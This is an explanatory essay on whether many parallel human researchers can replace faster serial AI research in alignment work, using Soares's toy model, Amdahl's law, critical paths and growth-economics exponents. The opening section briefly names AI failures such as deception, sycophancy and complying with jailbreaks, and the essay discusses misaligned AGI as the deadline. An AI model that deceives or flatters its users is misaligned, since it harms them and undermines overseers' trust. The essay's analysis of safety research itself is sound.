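# Can Many Human Researchers Substitute for Faster Serial Research in AI Alignment?

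## What parallel labour and serial speed mean

AI alignment research is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend, and of checking whether they do. Some failures are easy to identify. Researchers writing in 2026 on the alignment blog of the AI company Anthropic list deception, sycophancy (flattering the user at the expense of the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. Many of these failures have public benchmarks, so a team can try a remedy and measure the result. Other problems, such as how people should supervise a system that understands its work better than they do, have no comparably convenient test. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, whose results people can check by experiment, from conceptual alignment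 research, which they have to judge mainly by thinking about it.

Unlike most sciences, alignment research may have a deadline. If somebody builds a very powerful AI system that pursues the wrong aims, there may be no second attempt, so the research needed to prevent that mistake has to come first. Nobody knows when the deadline is, and AI itself may bring it closer. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) notes that the most advanced models already contribute to the development of their successors, and asks how alignment can keep up. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research* adds that AI systems will probably become useful for alignment at about the same time as they become better at capabilities research, the work that makes AI more powerful.

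People who accept that time may be short disagree about what to do. Kidd (2023), in *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, a memo on how to grow the field, proposes more teams working in parallel, partly because the existing teams may not have enough years to do the work in sequence. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a similar worry but holds that the scarce resource is time for work that must be done in sequence. If he is right, extra teams will mostly speed up the parts of the problem that weren't limiting progress.

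### The terms, with a house as the example

Suppose a firm is building a house. The foundations take three weeks, the walls five, the roof two, and the wiring and plaster four. Each job has to wait for the one before it, and each already has as many workers as can fit on the site. Another crew can put up the fence in the meantime.

*Parallel labour* is work that several people (or several copies of an AI system) do at the same time, as the fence crew and the bricklayers do. *Serial time* is the time taken by steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the last. The longest chain of such steps is the *critical path*, and its length is the shortest time the project can take at a given speed. The critical path for the house is fourteen weeks, so the family will still move in after fourteen weeks even if the firm hires a hundred more people for the fence.

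A *serial speedup* makes each step in the chain take less calendar time. Workers who move twice as fast would nearly halve the fourteen weeks. If one of those weeks is spent waiting for concrete to harden, the other thirteen shrink to six and a half, and the house takes seven and a half weeks.

A *researcher-year* is one researcher working for one year at ordinary human speed. The unit is useful for budgeting, but it leaves out the order in which the work happens, which is what the dispute is about.

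In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the economic resource of time as the ability of events to happen one after another, and suggests "serial causal depth" as a more descriptive name. For example, nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He also repeats the software industry saying that nine women can't have a baby in one month.

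Research, like hardening concrete, can take time that extra workers cannot shorten. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, imagines a robot factory that wants to produce robots faster or more cheaply. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to identify, install and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds. A good enough simulator of the production line would let them run many of the tests at once, so better tools can turn some serial time into parallel labour. Until such tools exist, there is a *parallelization ceiling*, a number of researchers beyond which further ones add nothing.

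The comparison with a house is imperfect because a builder knows the steps in advance from the drawings, whereas researchers learn which steps depend on which only as they go, and often only afterwards. This means no one can know in advance how long alignment's critical path is.

### A thousand researchers or twenty fast ones

If 1,000 researchers work for one year, and 20 others each do fifty years of work in that same year, both groups put in 1,000 researcher-years. The question is whether they make the same progress.

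Which group does better depends on how much of the work must be done in order. If the problem consists of 1,000 separate questions that each take one researcher a year at ordinary speed, the large group takes one question each, the fast researchers take fifty each, and both groups finish in a year. Now suppose it consists of fifty questions that each take a year at ordinary speed, and nobody can start one without the answer to the one before. After a year, the large group has answered only the first question, and most of its members have had nothing to do. The fast group has answered all fifty, which a single fast researcher could have done alone. Real research lies somewhere between these cases, and modellers use one number, the parallelization exponent, to describe where.

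Some research is done serially only because there are too few people to do it in parallel. If one of ten ideas is right and none depends on the results of the others, one researcher may need ten years to try them in turn, while ten researchers can try them all in one year. This is the most natural way for extra researchers to save serial time. It works best when people know which ideas are worth trying but can't tell which will succeed, and less well when the failure of one idea suggests the next.

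On this arithmetic alone, the fast group never does worse. *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 reading-group guide to a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives three reasons: a group has to divide the task into parts that can be done side by side, it generally has to put more effort into communication between the parts, and it can't do any single part as fast. A comparably enhanced fast mind should therefore do at least as well at anything a group can do. The guide raises one counterexample, that groups bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, but answers that one fast system could also take different approaches at different times.

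That answer seems too quick for human beings, who don't change their approach at will. Twenty people with fifty years each still have only twenty educations and twenty sets of blind spots. Trammell makes a similar point about AI systems, whose copies currently share their biases. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have got further in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have in the same time. A thousand varied researchers could therefore do better than twenty fast ones on some problems, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether alignment is one of them.

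### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom makes a general version of this contrast in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many domains, and he distinguishes three ways an intellect could do so.

Bostrom describes a *speed superintelligence* as one that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to think as that brain does. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024), he says that an emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This is about right, since four hours at that speed are equivalent to 40,000 hours of human work, or about four and a half years without sleep. In the same passage,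 a teacup falls so slowly from the fast mind's perspective that the mind has time to order a replacement and read a couple of scientific papers before the cup lands.

A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any present system. Bostrom imagines a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. He expects such a civilization to develop ideas very quickly.

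A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The gap in intelligence between it and people would be roughly like the gap between people and chimpanzees or elephants. Chimpanzees couldn't do physics even if they thought faster or a great many of them worked together.

Bostrom thinks that, other things equal, speed helps more with tasks that require a long series of sequential steps, while numbers help more with tasks that divide into parts or need many perspectives and skills. He also suspects that some problems are beyond any collective of ordinary humans, however large. These problems would have many interlocking parts, with steps that nobody can verify separately, and may need concepts that people can't invent or can't use. He mentions some scientific breakthroughs as possible examples and speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly for a similar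 reason. Conceptual alignment research looks uncomfortably similar to these problems, though the resemblance doesn't prove that it is one of them.

He adds, in the collective's favour, that any of the three forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. In alignment research, however, a large group of people that could eventually build something faster or cleverer than itself gains little from that ability if the deadline comes first.

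The thousand researchers and the twenty are nowhere near superintelligent. They represent small increases in two of Bostrom's dimensions, numbers and speed, with quality held fixed.

### Three versions of the question

Whether parallel labour can replace serial speed is several questions, and a good argument about one may not help answer the others.

The comparison is simplest when researchers in both groups are equally able, as most models assume. Any difference in progress then comes from how much the research steps depend on one another, how much effort it takes to work together, and how varied the researchers are.

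Funders who want fifty times as many researchers can't draw them all from the top of the present distribution, so the added people will on average be weaker than the fast researchers they stand in for. Whether their numbers can make up for this depends largely on how they are weaker. If they make more mistakes or need longer for the same step, having more people may compensate, provided that somebody can recognise the good results. But more people won't help if the step requires an idea that none of them would have. Bostrom similarly asks whether an office building full of literary hacks could have produced an equivalent of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

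Whether numbers can substitute for speed depends on the deadline, for strong and weak groups alike. Without a deadline, researchers at ordinary speed can follow a long chain for decades and hand it on to their students, so being slow only delays the result. But if the deadline is five years away and the critical path has ten steps of a year each, researchers at ordinary speed won't finish, however many there are, while researchers at fifty times human speed need about ten weeks. If the path has only four steps, both groups finish in time and the advantage in speed makes no difference. So someone who believes that speed generally beats numbers might still think that numbers are enough for alignment, and someone who believes that numbers generally beat speed might think they aren't enough.

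The outcome of interest is *transformative alignment research*, meaning research that changes whether advanced AI can be built safely and is finished before anyone builds such AI. A brilliant theory that arrives a year late doesn't qualify, nor does a timely improvement on a sycophancy benchmark if more capable systems go wrong in some other way. Plenty of useful work doesn't meet both conditions.

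Small results might still add up. Carlsmith hopes that safely automating empirical alignment research would allow a huge amount of it, and that this work would then help people automate the conceptual part safely too. If so, work that divides easily could lead to progress on work that doesn't. Someone who thinks the conceptual part has to come first will value the same labour much less.

### Where extra serial time comes from

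The two ways to get more steps done in sequence before the deadline are to work faster and to postpone the deadline.

Nobody knows how to make people think fifty times faster, so in practice the fast researchers would be AI systems. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine AI researchers that work fifty times faster than humans, so each does fifty years of work in a calendar year. Faster thinking accounts for only part of this speedup. Working around the clock contributes a factor of three, and part of the rest comes from better coordination and from handing easy tasks to weaker models.

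Faster thinking does not speed up the physical processes that research depends on. An experiment that requires a month of computing still takes a month, which feels like about four years to a researcher thinking at fifty times human speed. Yudkowsky observes that theoretical mathematics advances about as fast as mathematicians can think, whereas astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mainly by telescope time. As a rough test, he suggests that a laboratory that closes at night so its staff can sleep must be limited more by its staff than by its instruments. Conceptual alignment research is presumably closer to mathematics. Empirical alignment research varies, since some experiments take minutes and others need a new training run.

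Human supervision can also limit the speedup. *Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* describes a case in which an AI system writes papers that would each take a person 100 hours, and a person spends one hour reading and evaluating each one. The speedup is then 100, or up to 100 years of research every year, however fast the AI writes. That research comes close to a century of serial time only if each paper builds on the last, because papers on unrelated questions are parallel labour.

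A later deadline has none of these defects. It allows more time for human research, for slow experiments, and for people to change their minds. But a later deadline is hard to get. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that if alignment needs a lot of labour quickly, and humans are slow and few, then either AI does much of the work or developers have to hold back the most capable systems by a great deal.

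If AI systems make both alignment and capabilities research fifty times faster, the deadline arrives in a fiftieth of the time, and alignment researchers complete no more steps before it than they would have at the old pace. They gain serial time only to the extent that alignment research speeds up more than capabilities research. A delay adds labour as well as serial time, because 1,000 researchers who get two more years also put in 2,000 more researcher-years. Measuring the value of serial time alone therefore requires holding researcher-years fixed, as the comparison between the 1,000 researchers and the 20 does.

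## The argument that alignment research needs serial time

In 2013 Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked in a forum post whether humanity would do better with advanced AI if the world economy grew more slowly. He had grown up thinking economic growth was perhaps the largest part of human welfare, and he still thought so for a future of ordinary technological progress. But he expected the long-term outcome to depend on whether people first built "Friendly AI", a powerful system with aims that are good for humanity, or a powerful system without such aims. Most researchers would now call these aligned and unaligned AI.

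Yudkowsky argued that extra people help a team that only wants a powerful AI system more than a team that wants a safe one. The first kind of team can cobble its system together from many separate pieces and use more computing power to make up for gaps in its understanding. The second needs a theory of how the system can keep improving itself without its goals changing, and must also give it the right goals to begin with. Yudkowsky thought this work was more mathematical and depended more on insight, so it would parallelize less well. A richer world spends more on both kinds of project, but the unsafe kind benefits more from the money. He would therefore rather live in a world where unfriendly AI is due in 2055 than in one where it is due in 2035.

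He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should pass up chances to increase economic growth, though he wasn't proposing that anyone cause a recession. He was somewhat reluctant to publish his own ideas for raising growth.

### Yudkowsky's odds

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that the conclusion depended on a long list of claims all being true. He saw no way to defend a probability above one half for any of them, and he put the probability that all of them were true below 1 per cent.

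Yudkowsky answered with odds of 5 to 1 or 10 to 1 that the far future depends on the goals of a self-improving AI. He gave odds of 10 to 1 or better that, if it does, today's economic growth matters to that future through its effect on AI work. He gave the lowest odds, between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1 (a probability between 67 and 80 per cent), to the premise about parallelization, which he called the main weak point. Multiplied together, these figures give a probability between about a half and two thirds, compared with Christiano's 1 per cent.

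Yudkowsky distrusted this kind of multiplication anyway. A critic can make almost any event look improbable by splitting one route to it into enough steps and leaving out the other routes, and he thought someone could have "disproved" the moon landing this way. He preferred to compare the premise with its opposite. He said that even if there is only a weak case that work on safe AI parallelizes worse than work on unsafe AI, the case that it parallelizes better is weaker.

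That comparison justifies only a modest lean one way, because the odds are one person's judgement and he offered no data on how adding people had affected either kind of research. He also said that the debate had made him question his conclusion, though not yet reject it.

### Soares's toy model

In 2022, Soares applied the idea to researchers' choices about what to work on. He kept meeting people who said that their work made AI more powerful but helped alignment even more, so it was good on balance. Their argument relied on differential technological development, the idea that people should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Soares thought that in most such cases the work did more harm than good, and he used a toy model to explain why.

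Suppose that aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can) takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 divide into five-year chunks that people can work on in parallel. In principle, 180 researchers could finish them in five years. Soares thinks 1,800 researchers over ten years would be more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 researcher-years form four chunks that each need 25 years of serial work, so nobody can finish any of them sooner.

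Four researchers can work on the four long chunks at the same time, so the critical path is 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the field has one year to spare. Suppose some research completes all 900 years of the parallel work but brings AGI forward by two years. AGI then arrives in 24 years, when each long chunk is still a year from completion. The field has done at least nine tenths of the work but still has no aligned AGI, and Soares calls the lost two years a death sentence.

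Advancing capabilities in exchange for alignment progress is a mistake because it uses up scarce serial time to gain work that can be done in parallel, which is plentiful. A researcher who claims two units of alignment progress for each unit of capabilities progress has added up researcher-years without checking which ones limited the project, and a better ratio wouldn't help.

In this model, losing two years causes failure only if the deadline was at least 25 but less than 27 years away. With 40 years to go, the field would succeed despite the loss, and with 20 it would fail even without the loss. The model treats alignment as pass or fail, so research that is 96 per cent finished has no value. It also cannot show how often two years matter. Soares says his real picture of the research is more complicated, though he does expect serial time to be a key resource.

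### Why theory might take a generation

Most of the argument's force comes from the 25-year chunks, so it matters why anyone would expect research to contain them.

Soares thinks some progress requires the right concepts, and large teams don't produce concepts the way they produce measurements. His examples are Einstein's general theory of relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. He finds it hard to imagine getting either without one researcher withdrawing for a few years to rebuild the relevant ideas.

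Einstein worked on general relativity for about eight years, from 1907 to 1915, which is still much less than 25. To reach 25, Soares needs a further claim about generations of researchers. On his reading of history, a technical field often grows up around concepts that are subtly wrong, and the people who built it are too used to those concepts to see past them. Their students learn enough of the machinery to understand what is still confusing, and are young enough to find a new way of looking at it. He sees this pattern in analysis (the theory behind calculus), the mathematical study of mathematics itself, and quantum physics, and he quotes Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. If alignment needs three such rounds, he says, five years won't be enough however many people join, and even 25 seems fast to him.

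A reader of a related note by Soares thought that new and demanding fields usually take 30 or 40 years to mature, and couldn't think of a case where anyone had sped this up. But the reader and Soares were both relying on memory and impression, and neither had compiled a list of fields and counted how many changed direction without waiting for a new generation.

Soares sorts kinds of alignment research by how easily people can do them in parallel. His clearest example of parallel work is "AI psychologizing". If researchers had a fairly comprehensible artificial mind and good tools for looking inside it, many people could simultaneously study what it was thinking and how, though he doubts that the field will get that far. More generally, the closer work is to observing how present systems behave, the more people can do it at once. He places the theoretical understanding of minds and of optimization,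 the process by which a system steers towards a goal, at the serial end. Much of today's alignment research lies in between.

He makes an exception to his warning for some theoretical work on the nature of agents. He views this work more favourably, even though it might also make AI more powerful, partly because the alignment progress it offers is serial. He doesn't want everyone to switch to it, and he is pessimistic about its chances.

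### Few years, many researchers

Soares imagines a conscientious capabilities researcher who thinks the field should build nearly dangerous systems soon, so that alignment researchers have something real to study. The researcher admits that there may be few calendar years left at that point, but argues that there will be a great many researcher-years. On this view, once a misaligned system exists, the best minds will want to work on the problem, people will take it more seriously, and solving it will pay better.

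Soares doubts that people will behave so sensibly. He also expects the time to be short, because several groups tend to discover the same thing at once, laboratories publish or leak their insights, and enthusiasts will persuade themselves that it is fine to go ahead. But his main objection is that even if all the promised talent arrives, the plan works only if alignment needs little serial research.

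Another reason Soares doubts that a crowd would help is that the best alignment researchers don't "stack". If they did, four times as many would finish in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, anyone with enough vision to make real progress pursues a new direction. Yudkowsky and Christiano don't speed each other up, and other leading researchers haven't sped up either of them. Good support staff and a like-minded colleague might make one such person twice as fast. He says that he tried several ways of getting research leaders to work together and failed.

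He illustrates this with a second toy model, in which every leader's approach would work but takes 30 years. The solution then arrives 30 years after the first leader started, however many others join later. He concedes that real approaches take different amounts of time, so adding people shortens the expected wait a little.

How much parallel work shortens the wait depends on how widely the approaches vary. One reader objected that researchers' efforts do add up, because different people can explore different directions at the same time. Another simulated the best result in a sample from a heavy-tailed distribution, where a few results are far better than the rest, and found that it rose roughly in proportion to sample size. If alignment ideas are like that, a thousand researchers pursuing a thousand ideas would do much better than twenty pursuing twenty. The same reader noted that Soares's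 limit would still apply. If every approach needs some minimum time to produce results, trying more approaches can improve the best result but can't produce it sooner than that minimum.

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the essay in which Trammell describes the robot factory, helps show where the disagreement lies. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that write the same paper produce little more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if people can divide the research into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. Soares's leaders do different things, but he complains that nobody can combine what they produce.

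### Mathematics or engineering

In *All of Ivan Vendrov's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his forum comments, Vendrov points out that Soares's examples all concern mathematics or theory, which he thinks is almost uniquely serial among human activities. He argues that engineering is typically much more parallel, citing the speed of technological progress in wartime.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied that the choice of examples was no accident. Engineering problems have a specification, he said, whereas nobody yet knows what a solution to alignment would involve even in principle. He added that once somebody has worked that out, the field could probably use an enormous amount of engineering talent in parallel, on implementation, small improvements and established measures of progress.

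Both sides agree that large numbers of people can do engineering quickly, but they disagree about whether alignment has become engineering yet. This is hard to judge from inside a field. Another forum user observed that many people in deep learning, the method behind today's AI, didn't notice when their field solved its central problem, and that some may still not have noticed. A field could therefore have a good enough framework without its researchers knowing it, and most productive work in any field is on small problems. Since Bensinger replied in the early 2020s, alignment researchers have built more benchmarks and experimental methods. These make the work look more like engineering, but researchers can use efficient methods and still measure the wrong things.

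Yudkowsky thought the theory of stable self-improvement was the likelier point of failure. A commenter on his 2013 post was more worried about giving the system the right goals, because that problem is more philosophical. In the commenter's view, the world has plenty of technical talent that alignment could recruit later, but much less untapped philosophical talent. If that is right, adding researchers might deal with the problem that worried Yudkowsky most but not with the problem of goals. This view would also fit Carlsmith's distinction between empirical and conceptual research.

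### Which work is serial?

If serial work limits progress, the natural advice is to put people on it first and let parallel work wait. Vendrov agrees that researchers should be very reluctant to use up serial time, but he notes that putting serial work first works best when an all-knowing manager assigns each hour of research to the right problem. Real institutions misjudge, and they sometimes learn which problem matters from the results of parallel research. Bensinger asked why the argument needed such a manager. Vendrov answered that it didn't strictly need one, but that the less this assumption holds, the less there is to gain from favouring work that merely looks serial.

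This weakens the advice to researchers more than it weakens the warning about deadlines. If nobody can tell which work lies on the critical path, losing two years is still dangerous, and perhaps more so, because researchers will work on the wrong problems for some of the remaining years.

A harder case for Soares is serial work that can't start until AI is more capable. A reader raised this about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Researchers can't make much sense of the internal features of a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, but they can interpret most of those in a larger network trained on a wide range of photographs. Learning to interpret a new kind of network may also take several steps, each of which depends on the last. Building a more capable AI system might then use up some of the time left but allow the next step to begin.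 The reader asked which level of capability would teach researchers the most for the time it uses up. Soares's toy model can't be used to answer this, because it assumes that all the work can start today.

Another reader asked whether building unaligned AGI has its own critical path. If it does, and an alignment researcher speeds up only the parallel part of capabilities research, the deadline hardly moves and Soares's objection is much weaker. The reader suspected that Soares would deny that much serial work remains in capabilities research. The belief that AGI needs only more of the present methods, and no fundamentally new ideas, would support that denial. The case against "two units for one" therefore depends on the assumption that alignment still needs deep new ideas and AGI doesn't. Someone who thinks that both need them, or that neither does, has much less reason to accept that case.

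### A craft instead of a theory

One reader found Soares persuasive if success means a complete theory of alignment, but suggested that a workable craft might be enough for systems up to a certain level of ability. People built bridges that stood up long before they had a theory of materials. Developers could use systems they had aligned by craft to help extend the craft to the next, more capable ones. As long as the craft stayed ahead of the systems' abilities, the field would have reached what the reader called "alignment escape velocity".

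This would replace one 25-year chain with a series of shorter ones, and AI systems could do part of the work on each. But it depends on AI improving gradually. The reader expected AI to take at least a few years to go from the level of a village idiot to that of the mathematician John von Neumann, and longer to go well beyond it. Developers would probably also have to agree not to build systems more powerful than they knew how to align. If capabilities jumped instead, methods learned on weaker systems might fail on the first system powerful enough to matter, and researchers would have no time to fix them.

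Defenders of the serial argument say they are not asking for perfection. Yudkowsky says he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive piece of engineering with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes that present techniques can't meet even this standard. So the two sides may want much the same level of safety, and the question is whether people can reach it by trial and correction on systems that are still too weak for mistakes to be catastrophic.

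### Whether the general pace matters

Christiano had a more general reason for doubting Yudkowsky's 2013 conclusion. He argues that humans create most of the problems that could permanently change their future, so faster progress brings forward both the problems and the means of solving them at almost the same rate. If the world of 1800 had been replaced with that of 1900, he suggests, the years from 1800 to 1900 would have been more pleasant, and in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner. He considers the relative speed of different kinds of progress about ten times as important as the overall speed.

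Yudkowsky could accept nearly all of this, since his claim was that general growth gives a relative advantage to the kind of AI research that parallelizes better. Christiano thought the effect, if real, was tiny compared with other consequences of growth. Growth speeds up most things people are trying to do, such as education and better government, while war, accidents and ageing speed up less or not at all. He also found the premise odd. If a dam is safe only when its builders understand it, few people would conclude that a larger team makes it more dangerous because somebody might stumble on a way to build it without understanding it. In a later interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, he appears to reject the idea that safety research parallelizes worse.

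The dam is a good challenge but an imperfect comparison. A dam's builders usually want it to hold, and they don't have competitors rushing to finish a worse dam in the same valley.

According to another reply to Yudkowsky, growth makes research less parallel, even if all his other assumptions hold. If the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence the work that once took several people, each starting from ignorance. Driverless cars and better coffee lids, for example, give a researcher more time to think. On this view, growth is like slowing down time, which should help projects that parallelize badly.

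The effect is real but probably small. An alignment researcher who saves an hour of driving a day can work nine hours instead of eight, but so can someone building unsafe AI. The reply also assumes that growth needn't change the number of AI researchers, whereas Yudkowsky expected a wealthier world to have more of them. Spending on AI has since grown far faster than the world economy, which suggests that general growth was never the main influence on how fast AI advances. If so, the argument matters more for decisions about AI research itself, where Soares applied it.

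### Proposals for making theory more parallel

A forum user who accepted Soares's view asked what could be done about it. Several of the suggestions would make a single researcher faster without dividing the thinking. Assistants could cook for the researcher and mow the lawn. Experts could be on call, so that a researcher who needs unfamiliar mathematics can ask a tutor instead of spending a month with a textbook. AI models trained to assist with research could do some of the same work. All of these use the labour of other people or machines to speed up serial work modestly, which fits Soares's guess that support might double a leader's pace.

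Another answer was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and expect about 1 per cent of them to succeed. Another user liked the idea but thought it didn't quite answer the question, since it amounted to having many serial researchers work in parallel and hoping one succeeds.

The person who proposed the small teams also guessed, from his experience in academia, that between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers interested in the same topic would make each other more productive. To do so, they have to think about a new problem in similar enough ways and get on well enough. Ten researchers form 45 possible pairs, so probably none of them will match. A thousand form about 500,000 pairs, of which between 500 and 2,500 would match if the people could find each other. Researchers might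 therefore stack in a field of a thousand even if they don't in a field of ten, so Soares's failed attempts are weaker evidence about a large field than about a small one.

One commenter on the 2013 post thought that existing institutions already do much to help researchers work in parallel. Peer review, for example, lets mathematicians rely on results they haven't checked themselves, which has let them explore new areas quickly. Yudkowsky proposed something more drastic, a secret project run by a government that understood the danger, where thousands of researchers could share ideas without helping anyone build unsafe AI. He thought this would make the work more parallel but might not remove the serial depth, and he considered it politically impossible.

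### Which premises are empirical

Until the work is finished, nobody can settle whether alignment contains a long chain of dependent steps. In Soares's model, the 25 years and the one-tenth share of serial work are both illustrative.

Other premises can be tested now with ordinary evidence. Historians could count how many theoretical fields had to wait for a new generation and how many didn't. Economists can measure how much faster a field moves when more people enter it, and experimenters can compare one long attempt at a problem with many short ones. The time between the first nearly dangerous systems and the deadline is also a factual question, but for now it can only be forecast.

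The choice between a craft and a theory depends partly on how much risk to accept, which experiments can't settle. But until they reach a model whose failure they couldn't survive, researchers can test whether methods developed on weaker systems still work on each more capable model.

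## Models of how many people equal a given speedup

Soares's toy model describes one project that extra people can't finish any sooner. It doesn't give a general formula for how many people equal a given speedup. Computer scientists and economists have such formulas, although they devised them for processors, schedules and whole economies. Each formula depends on one or two quantities, such as the share of the work that is serial. People who disagree about those quantities can disagree about whether matching a fifty-fold speedup would take fifty people or half a million, or whether no number of people would be enough.

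Let N be the number of researchers and s their speed, where ordinary human speed is 1. For simplicity, assume that a speedup applies to everything the researchers do, including experiments, and that added researchers are as able as the existing ones.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law comes from computing, where it limits how much faster a program can run on many processors than on one. Suppose that a share f of the work is strictly serial and that the rest divides perfectly. If one researcher needs one unit of time for the whole job, N researchers need f for the serial part and (1 − f)/N for the rest, so

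speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/N).

If a tenth of the work is serial, 10 researchers finish 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 finish 9.2 times as fast, and 1,000 finish 9.9 times as fast. Adding researchers can never produce more than a 10-fold speedup, because the serial tenth takes just as long however many there are.

Even a very small serial share limits the speedup. In a 2019 Taylor & Francis book, Vivek Kale gives the example of a program that is 99 per cent parallel. On 100 processors it runs only about 50 times as fast as on one, so half of the added capacity is wasted.

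Solving the formula for N gives the number of people who match a speedup of s:

N = (1 − f) / (1/s − f).

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of the work is serial, 9 people match a five-fold speedup and 81 match a nine-fold one, but no number of people matches a ten-fold one. Matching a fifty-fold speedup takes 99 people if 1 per cent of the work is serial and about 980 if 1.9 per cent is, and it is impossible at 2 per cent. People could therefore replace a speedup that large only if almost none of the work were serial. Amdahl's law can't be used to determine whether they could, because nobody can estimate the serial share of alignment research to within a tenth of a percentage point.

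*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, applies similar reasoning to AI research. Many copies of an AI system can share routine work, such as tuning settings and optimizing code. But the paper treats the search for new architectures, training methods and theories as fundamentally serial, so more copies don't help. An AI system that thought 100 times as fast as a person could still get through a year of that search in a few days. If conceptual alignment research is like this, hiring more people would speed it up very little. If nine tenths of the work were serial, even unlimited headcount would make it only 11 per cent faster. The claim depends on insight being strictly serial, but several people can look for the same new idea in different places.

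Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. Sun and Ni (1992), in *Scalable problems and memory bounded speedup*, compared this assumption with others, including one that fixes the time and lets the job grow. Parallel labour looks far better when the job can grow. If a project takes one researcher a year and a tenth of it is serial, 100 researchers could finish a project about 90 times as large in the same time, provided only the parallel part grows.

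The growing job is the better model for a funder who wants more useful results each year, and who can fairly call it a success when a field publishes 90 times as much. Transformative alignment research is better described as a fixed job, because the work needed to make advanced AI safe doesn't depend on how many people are available to do it.

### The critical path

In Soares's example, 100 of the 1,000 researcher-years are in four 25-year chunks that can't be divided. Four people can work on these chunks at the same time while others do the rest, so a large team can finish in 25 years, 40 times as fast as one researcher. Amdahl's law is easy to misapply here. Treating all 100 years as serial gives a minimum time of 100 years and a maximum speedup of 10, but none of the four chunks has to wait for another.

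The critical-path bound avoids this mistake by asking for the length of the longest chain instead of the share of serial work. Let D be the longest chain of dependent steps, in years at ordinary speed, and W the total work in researcher-years. Then

duration ≥ the larger of D/s and W/(sN).

D/s is the time the longest chain takes if nobody working on it has to wait for help, and W/(sN) is the time the team takes to do all the work if everyone is always busy. The project takes at least as long as the larger of the two. With Soares's numbers, D is 25 and W is 1,000.

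| Researchers | Speed | Years for the longest chain | Years for all the work | Shortest duration in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Forty people can meet the 25-year bound exactly. Four of them take the long chunks, and the other 36 each do five of the 180 short ones. Adding more people would not shorten the time, but forty people working five times as fast would finish in 5 years.

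People and speed are perfect substitutes up to W/D, or 40 researchers. A team of 20 that would take 50 years can finish in 25 by doubling its size or working twice as fast. Beyond 40, adding people saves no more time, so 1,000 ordinary researchers would take 25 years, while 20 researchers working fifty times faster would take one year.

The bound also slightly changes the lesson of Soares's story. When AGI arrives in 24 years instead of 26, no amount of hiring would save the project, but 40 researchers working about 4 per cent faster would finish just in time. Near the deadline, modest help for the people on the longest chain can be worth more than adding many people everywhere else.

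This is the shortest possible duration, and a team reaches it only by starting the long chunks early. Suppose the 40 researchers begin with the short chunks because those look more manageable. After 20 years they have finished 160 of the 180. If four of them then start the long chunks, the project ends in year 45. Vendrov's doubt about all-knowing managers matters here because a field that can't tell which chunks are long may lose 20 years even though everybody is busy during that time.

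The fast researchers' advantage shrinks if part of the chain, like the hardening concrete, doesn't speed up with them. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell when a crash programme to build AGI would become feasible, gives the example of lengthy training in the physical world. If 5 of Soares's 25 years were spent waiting for such processes, researchers who thought fifty times as fast would need 5.4 years for the chain instead of half a year, a speedup of less than five-fold. Quicker feedback from experiments would then help more than even faster thinking, and extra people would help only if they could make the feedback quicker.

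### The power law of growth economics

Nobody can map the critical path of an entire research field in advance, so growth economists use a single number, the parallelization exponent λ, to describe how the speed of progress depends on the number of researchers. Multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the speed of progress by N^λ, where λ is usually between 0 and 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a standard form of the equation:

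rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β).

R is research output, A is the current level of technology, and δ is a constant. The exponent 1 − β reflects that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress, because people working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. Economists call this duplication the "stepping on toes" effect.

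At a given level of technology, a serial speedup of s multiplies the rate of progress by s, while N times the people multiply it by N^λ. The two are equal when

N = s^(1/λ).

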